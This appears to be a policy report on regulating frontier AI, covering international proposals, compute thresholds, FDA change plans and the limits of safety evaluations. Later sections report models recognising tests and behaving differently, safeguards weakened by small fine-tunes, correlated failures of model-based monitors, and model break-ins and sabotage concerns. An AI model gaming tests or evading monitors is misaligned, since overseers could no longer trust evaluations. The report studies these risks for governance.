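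The bargain over civilian technology may be easier to imitate. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Poorer countries would get something in return, but outsiders could see a club of rich countries deciding who gets chips much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

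### Proposals for a halt

Some people want to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and put even small clusters of advanced chips under monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also prohibit research that might lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That ban would be harder to enforce than limits on chips, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

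More people now favour at least slowing AI development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further than the laboratories by calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

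In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

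They disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If that takes an extra year or two of work, the United States might manage alone. If it takes ten, Lifland is right that the work depends on an agreement with China, and a pause without one could just use up the United States' lead.

### International action by December 2026

The closest thing to official support for an IAEA-like body is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed it with the president of the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability levels. Neither the United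 States nor China signed.

Two days later, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and any new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Publishing the weights of more models would weaken chip controls, because people could use and modify those models without the chips needed to train them. The US and China did agree that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis, but it gives neither government a right to inspect the other.

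On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

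The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

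UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power for poorer countries, similar to the non-proliferation treaty's promise of civilian technology. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework would mean common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither his proposal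 nor the Paris Call would require anyone to declare data centres or account for chips, give international inspectors the right to enter those centres, or set a point at which development must stop.

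## Whether a regulator can define an AI model and find everyone who builds one

Approval, compulsory audits and inspections of data centres all require officials to know which models the rules cover and who is building them. Drug regulators seldom have this problem, because a medicine is easy to identify and hard to sell in secret. Carpenter and Ezell worked out what makes that possible. The approval of medicines, in their account, rests on six conditions:

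- An identifiable product. A molecule is the same in the last trial as in the first, and the same in every pharmacy, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients.
- Identifiable firms. Somebody has to pay for the trials, claim the patent and submit the application, whoever discovered the molecule.
- Tests that measure the risk. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can estimate how often a new one will damage it.
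- Visible testing. A company has to tell the FDA before it tries a drug on people, and it needs clinics, doctors and patients to run the trial.
- Visible development. Insurers mostly pay for drugs on their approved lists, licensed doctors prescribe them, and the police pursue people who make drugs illegally.
- An industry small enough to watch. There are many drug companies, but far fewer work on any one disease, and the medical professions do some of the policing.

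The law helped create several of these conditions. Congress defined what counts as a new drug, for instance, and companies set up departments to deal with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell therefore did not treat AI's poor fit in 2024 as permanent. Whether tests can measure AI's risks, one of the conditions, is a large question of its own. On the other five, new laws have since made the biggest developers easier to identify, but people who copy or modify their models are no easier to track.

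### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can pool reports about a drug or a hip implant because the patients all had much the same product. Products built on the same AI model can differ from one another and change over time. A bank might fine-tune a general-purpose model on its own documents and let it search customer records, and a month later the developer might replace the underlying version. If the bank's assistant then made a dangerous mistake, officials would have to work out whether a thousand other products built on the same model shared the fault.

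In the European Union, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change is significant. As a rough test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1%. Almost every ordinary business customer therefore avoids these duties, which is sensible, but the test also misses some dangerous changes. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents.

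### How the FDA handles medical AI that changes

The FDA has more experience than any other American safety regulator with AI products that change after approval. Its list of authorised AI medical devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most of them help doctors read scans. None uses generative AI, which produces text or images.

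Device law assumes a product will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A maker that later changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety generally has to apply again. Many makers avoid this by locking the model so that it stops learning once on sale.

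In 2022 Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes in its original application and the FDA approves them along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts. The maker lists the specific changes it plans, explains how it will develop and test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product.

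For example, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained its model under an approved plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for the share of patients with the disease, and the share without it, that it classified correctly. The maker could not use any patient's data in both the training set and the final test, and had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

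Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Use may be growing, since the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted plans for 30 of the 295 devices cleared in 2025. Dabek and colleagues could not say what deterred the other makers. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing them is often impossible for the most innovative products.

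Recalls are a rough measure of how well the FDA's system catches faults. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled a total of 182 times by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices that took the same route to market. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

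Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, half of them within 458 days. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

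These figures support testing before sale only weakly, because a company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways. They are also weaker evidence about software than they seem. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 12% of the 239 devices that combine software with hardware and 2% of the 664 that are software alone. Software may be safer, or its failures may be less visible. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a slow decline in accuracy, because nobody has to report one. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers had fixed with an ordinary software update.

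### Whether change plans would suit a general-purpose model

In August 2026 the FDA asked for public feedback on how to regulate generative AI medical devices. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, and the chatbot tells patients whether to go to hospital. If the model changes, the chatbot may start giving different advice even though its maker has changed nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several ideas from the FDA's discussion paper. Device makers might retest their devices at intervals or have clinicians review samples of the output. A model's developer could also choose to give the FDA confidential information for device makers to refer to in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing this information would not mean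 the FDA had approved the model, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product was safe.

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has suggested this approach before but been reluctant to adopt it. She adds that current rules require new checks when a maker changes a design, whereas a generative device may drift without any distinct change to trigger them. The discussion paper is not a policy, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers.

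A change plan could partly settle the argument about when a general-purpose model needs a new licence. An approved plan might let a developer make its model faster or better at Portuguese without seeking approval again, provided the model still refused dangerous requests as reliably and its scores on hacking and biology tests stayed below agreed limits. The developer would need a new review to release a new generation of the model or to give it the ability to operate a computer by itself. Officials would then not have to examine every weekly update.

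Fibresolve does one job, and two numbers capture most of what matters about its performance. A general-purpose model has no single job, so an update plan for it would be only as good as the plan's list of dangerous abilities. Developers sometimes discover an ability only after training, too late to include it in the plan. The plan would also bind only the company that signed it, so it would suit routine updates to a closed model but give no control over strangers who modify a downloaded one.

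### Finding the developers by counting computation

Most laws on frontier models use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls this number an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

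For most language models, a simple rule gives the approximate figure:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

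One of the Commission's examples, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^22, operations. That is just below 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well below California's threshold of 10^26 but well above 10^25, where the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to test it, report incidents and secure it against theft.

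The Commission has had to choose these numbers without a natural boundary to guide it. It first proposed 10^22 operations for general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, then raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the smaller models it had looked at were academic projects that the law should not cover. The guidelines also make exceptions for models such as a chess program that took 10^24 operations to train, which is not a general-purpose model because it can only play chess.

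If the threshold for regulation is high, the industry seems small enough to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator could assess each run without burdening anyone else. The data centres needed for these runs are also hard to hide. In this respect, AI resembles medicines quite closely, at least for the leading developers.

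### Why a fixed line wears out

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition already looks doubtful. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, and in DeepSeek's own tests it did about as well as the leading closed models of the time. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

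Better training methods further weaken thresholds based on training computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given ability had halved about every eight months, though the figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, an ability that first took 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take less than 10^25, the EU's threshold, after two years and three months. A developer could then build a model with that ability without reaching either threshold.

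Supporters of thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold so that it always covers only a few systems. But a threshold meant to cover every model that could help somebody build a biological weapon would have to fall as training improves. It would eventually cover hundreds of developers, making the industry too large to monitor.

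Developers can also improve a model by using more computation each time someone runs it, for example by letting it reason at length before answering, or by generating a hundred answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none creates any duty based on this later computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of the two amounts, with a weight for each. If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training computation could make up the difference with ten times as much computation in use. This sum would describe a model's abilities better, but it would be an awkward legal test because officials can check the total used in training, which happens before release, whereas each user of a downloaded model decides how long to run it.

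Distillation makes the count of training operations even more misleading. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Suppose the weaker model has 70 billion parameters and has already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training it on 10 billion tokens of the strong model's answers adds only 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the earlier amount. The weaker model may gain much of the strong model's skill while its total stays below both thresholds.

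Thresholds are still useful, and *Beyond Training* recommends them as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. The EU already does this to some extent, since the Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act also count a company's revenue or spending. Such a test is harder to avoid, because a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model still has the same revenue and usually spends the savings on a better model. But it would miss a small company that copied a dangerous ability cheaply.

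### Open models and foreign developers

The law can bind the publisher of an open-weight model only before publication. The EU's guidelines exempt free, open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer still has to assess the most capable ones. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that people running downloaded copies would have the compliance staff or inside knowledge to test them properly.

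How much this weakens approval depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. If it were six months, a regulator that refused a closed model in January could expect an open model with similar abilities around July, unless the same rule blocked that one too. The best open models now come from Chinese companies, which American law can't require to apply for approval. The US government could forbid American firms to host these models, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading them.

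On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly answered the charge in talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

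The disagreement matters for approval because nobody can distil a model without seeing its answers. If the American official is right, holding back a closed model would also hold back its imitators, giving the regulator more than the usual few months. If Chinese developers would have caught up anyway, a strict American rule would mainly delay American products.

Foreign drug companies are easier to regulate because, wherever they are based, they need FDA approval to sell to Americans. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug rules were once looser than American ones, and that Europe then moved towards the American standard, though many people would have expected American rules to loosen. But those drug companies wanted paying customers in countries with strict rules, and an AI company that gives its weights away may not need such customers. China's approval process concentrates on what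 public chatbots say and was not designed to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that is good at hacking.

### Tests and models that stay inside the company

A drug trial is visible to outsiders partly because it needs patients. An AI developer can test a model many times on its own computers, and outsiders will learn of a bad result only if the company records and discloses it. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that developers were even recording all their tests. California now requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but officials can't tell from a summary which tests a company ran but left out. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators it would place inside companies could see more.

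Development has become somewhat easier to observe, and the European Commission may now learn of a model while it is still in training. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 operations or the developer can expect it to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers could argue that its duties had not yet begun.

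Internal use also weakens a regulator's threat to refuse approval. A drug company earns almost nothing from an unapproved drug, so it has a strong incentive to satisfy the FDA. An AI developer can get much of the benefit of an unapproved model without selling it, by using it to write its software and design its next model. The longer it can do so, the less it loses from a delay in release. To have the leverage the FDA has over drug companies, a regulator would also need some control over internal use, starting no later than the end of training.

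For the next few years, a government could probably apply approval rules to the few companies that sell access to the most capable closed models. Their data centres and spending make them easy to find, and a closed model stays on computers that the company controls, so officials can order changes or have it withdrawn. The government would control access to any particular ability for a much shorter time, perhaps only the months before an open model matched it. It largely could not enforce approval rules on people who download and alter a model, however well it defined the original product.

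## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough

After identifying a model and its developer, a regulator still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Aviation and nuclear regulators can check a design against numerical safety targets. AI developers run many tests, but nobody has set a comparable target for their models, and few of the tests could show that a model met one.

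### Targets for aircraft and reactors

The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, its 2024 guidance on aircraft systems, sets stricter limits for faults that could do more harm:

| Worst effect of the fault | FAA's term for the limit | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
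| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. At the time, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft might have 100 different faults capable of destroying it and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each fault to one occurrence per billion hours.

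In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a target of no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious core damage per reactor per year. With about 95 reactors, that would mean no more than about one such accident in the United States every century. The worldwide rate has been higher, with five serious core accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or one in 4,000. The comparison is rough, since American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design, but it helps people outside the industry judge whether the industry's calculations are too optimistic.

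### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers can't fly a prototype for billions of hours to see how often it crashes, so they draw a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They can measure how often a pump or a valve fails, and they use those rates to calculate the probability of the disaster. They add the probabilities of two failures if either would be enough to cause the disaster (a good approximation when both probabilities are small), and multiply them if both failures have to happen together.

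Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in a million demands. But if 5% of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, or 50 times as often. A third generator using the same fuel would hardly help. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's emergency diesel generators.

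Programs written by different people can still fail for the same reasons. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program. Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on each version. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their faults had been independent, partly because different students made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

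Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did. A developer might use one copy to write software and another to check it for dangerous flaws. The copies have identical weights, so whatever misled the first may well mislead the second. Suppose each copy lets a flaw through once in 1,000 times. If their failures were independent, a flaw would get past both copies once in a million times, but if the second copy misses half of the flaws that the first missed, this happens once in 2,000 times.

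Using another company's model for the check should help, though probably less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Before multiplying failure probabilities as reactor engineers do, a developer would have to measure how often its safeguards failed together.

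### What a clean test record proves

Testers can also estimate a failure rate directly, by running many trials and counting the failures. If they see none, a simple rule gives the highest rate that the results leave plausible. Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

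(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Showing that it's below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. China's security assessment tests a chatbot with at least 1,000 questions, and a chatbot that answered 1,000 acceptably could still give a bad answer about once in every 330. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures daily.

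AI developers have an advantage here over drug companies because they can run millions of short tests in a few days. Long tasks cost more, and a person or another model has to judge the results. The harder problem is that the rule only works if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million rewordings of 100 questions, for example, are much closer to 100 trials than to 3 million.

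A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which trials are counted. Anthropic searched its test records twice for break-ins by its models. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million.

Testers also differ from users. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers mostly test AI for a typical adult, and that their staff, mainly adult technical professionals, look for the failures that occur to people like themselves. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would probably have ignored the suggestion, so a test with adults might have recorded it as a harmless mistake. Williams and Scurrell propose adding attacks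 by experts, monitoring after release, and outside tests that simulate users of different ages. Their evidence is a collection of reported cases, so it can't show how many harms these measures would prevent.

Attackers look for requests that will get past a safeguard rather than sending a random sample. If a safeguard fails on average once in 100,000 independent attempts, a program that makes 300,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. For deliberate misuse, the average failure rate therefore matters less than how hard it is to find a weakness and how quickly the developer notices the attempts.

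Aviation has had a similar problem with ordinary software. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could run enough tests to confirm the failure rates that flight-control software needs. The FAA accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, instead of asking for a probability that such software contains a bug. Under this standard, the makers of the most critical programs trace the code to written requirements and test every decision in it. Regulators can therefore approve a product without measuring its failure rate, but they need some other reason to trust it, and an AI model's weights don't yet provide one.

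### What AI evaluations measure

Developers and outside testers mostly evaluate frontier models' dangerous abilities, safeguards, and tendencies. To assess abilities, they might check whether a model can plan the steps needed to make a virus or take over a computer network. This kind of test can be very informative without millions of trials, because a model that fails at the easy steps despite skilled help is unlikely to manage the whole job. The main danger is that the testers missed a better way to use the model, which somebody else might discover after release.

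Tests of ability become less useful as models improve, because a model that passes every test might be only slightly above the danger level or far above it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this had happened by February 2026 to most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its models couldn't automate research. Even if all 16 had given a reassuring answer, up to about 17% of similar staff might have disagreed (at 95% confidence). The employees might also have been wrong about what the model could do.

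Tests of safeguards check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether other programs catch the ones it accepts. If specialists try to get past the safeguards for 500 hours and fail, the test shows that the safeguards would stop someone of similar skill who spent no more time than that. It shows much less about whether they would stop a thousand attackers who share what they learn.

Evaluators test a model's tendencies by putting it in situations where it could lie to its users, break a rule or sabotage a task, and recording what it does. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University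 uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic. An AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised a test.

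Test scores also become less reliable once companies compete on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Keeping a benchmark's questions and scoring secret, so that developers couldn't tailor their models to it, narrowed the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation assumes that benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones customers value, and the paper treats its results as hypotheses to check against real markets. Still, the results give a regulator some reason to keep its own questions secret, but not to rely on secrecy alone.

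### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to turn such tests into a judgement about catastrophe. A large part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic grades its main claims in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company has failed to notice. Four claims support this:

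- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training processes suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour make it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it. That can be sound if the claims rest on separate evidence, just as two independent generators are more reliable than one. But a model that could recognise tests might undermine several of the claims at once, and one limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

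*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models.

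The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so a reassuring result from those methods is weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had earlier cited limited abilities as one reason for agreeing that two previous models posed little risk of sabotage. This kind of argument can be good, but it weakens as models become more capable. The developer must then rely on safeguards and training, where its evidence is poorest.

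In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low but found that the report didn't establish it, because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. With only the report's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. Some of this evidence appeared only after people had started using the model, so an official deciding whether to allow its release could not have had it.

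By autumn the same question had become harder to answer. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August threshold for concern was AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped it up. The company said its models had not reached that point, but it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive confidential data by then, but outsiders can't easily check its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this is because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,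 to avoid helping competitors.

### Company thresholds and public targets

Özcan compared AI with older industries for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In the older industries, a developer usually tests for conditions defined in advance, rates the resulting risk and often has to take a specific action to reduce it. Özcan found that AI companies watch for loosely defined conditions and may respond in loosely defined ways. Inspectors had no mandate to check continuously that companies did so. Even in California, large developers define the conditions themselves.

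Most company thresholds also measure something different from a regulator's target such as the one for reactors, which limits the chance of an accident. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, the company must add safeguards before releasing a model that could give meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological weapon. This is a reasonable trigger for more caution, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place. California's law describes a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and also gives no acceptable probability.

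Even the words that companies use for risk have no fixed scale. Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions "very low" in February and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE says Anthropic attributed the change to the break-ins. If an aircraft maker moved a fault from "extremely improbable" to "extremely remote", it would be admitting that the fault might happen up to 100 times as often as the limit for a catastrophic fault allows. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its change in rating meant that the risk had doubled or had become 100 times as high.

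It would be easier to set a safety target for AI than to show that a model meets it. Suppose a government decided that frontier AI as a whole should cause no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years. If five developers each released four major models a year, there would be 200,000 releases in that time, so each release could carry a risk of no more than one in 200,000. No developer could confirm this by counting safe answers in tests, because the target covers everything that might happen while the model is in use. The developer would need something like a fault tree, with reliable estimates of how often each safeguard fails and how often the safeguards fail together.

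### Risks without known probabilities

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Carpenter and Ezell consider this kind of uncertainty one of the main obstacles to approving AI the way the FDA approves medicines. Drug reviewers mostly know which injuries to look for, but nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with AI. Tests may therefore give good evidence about the dangers they cover but none about others.

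Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. (Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. AI might also start improving itself quickly, so she thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She also thinks outside auditors can't verify the companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

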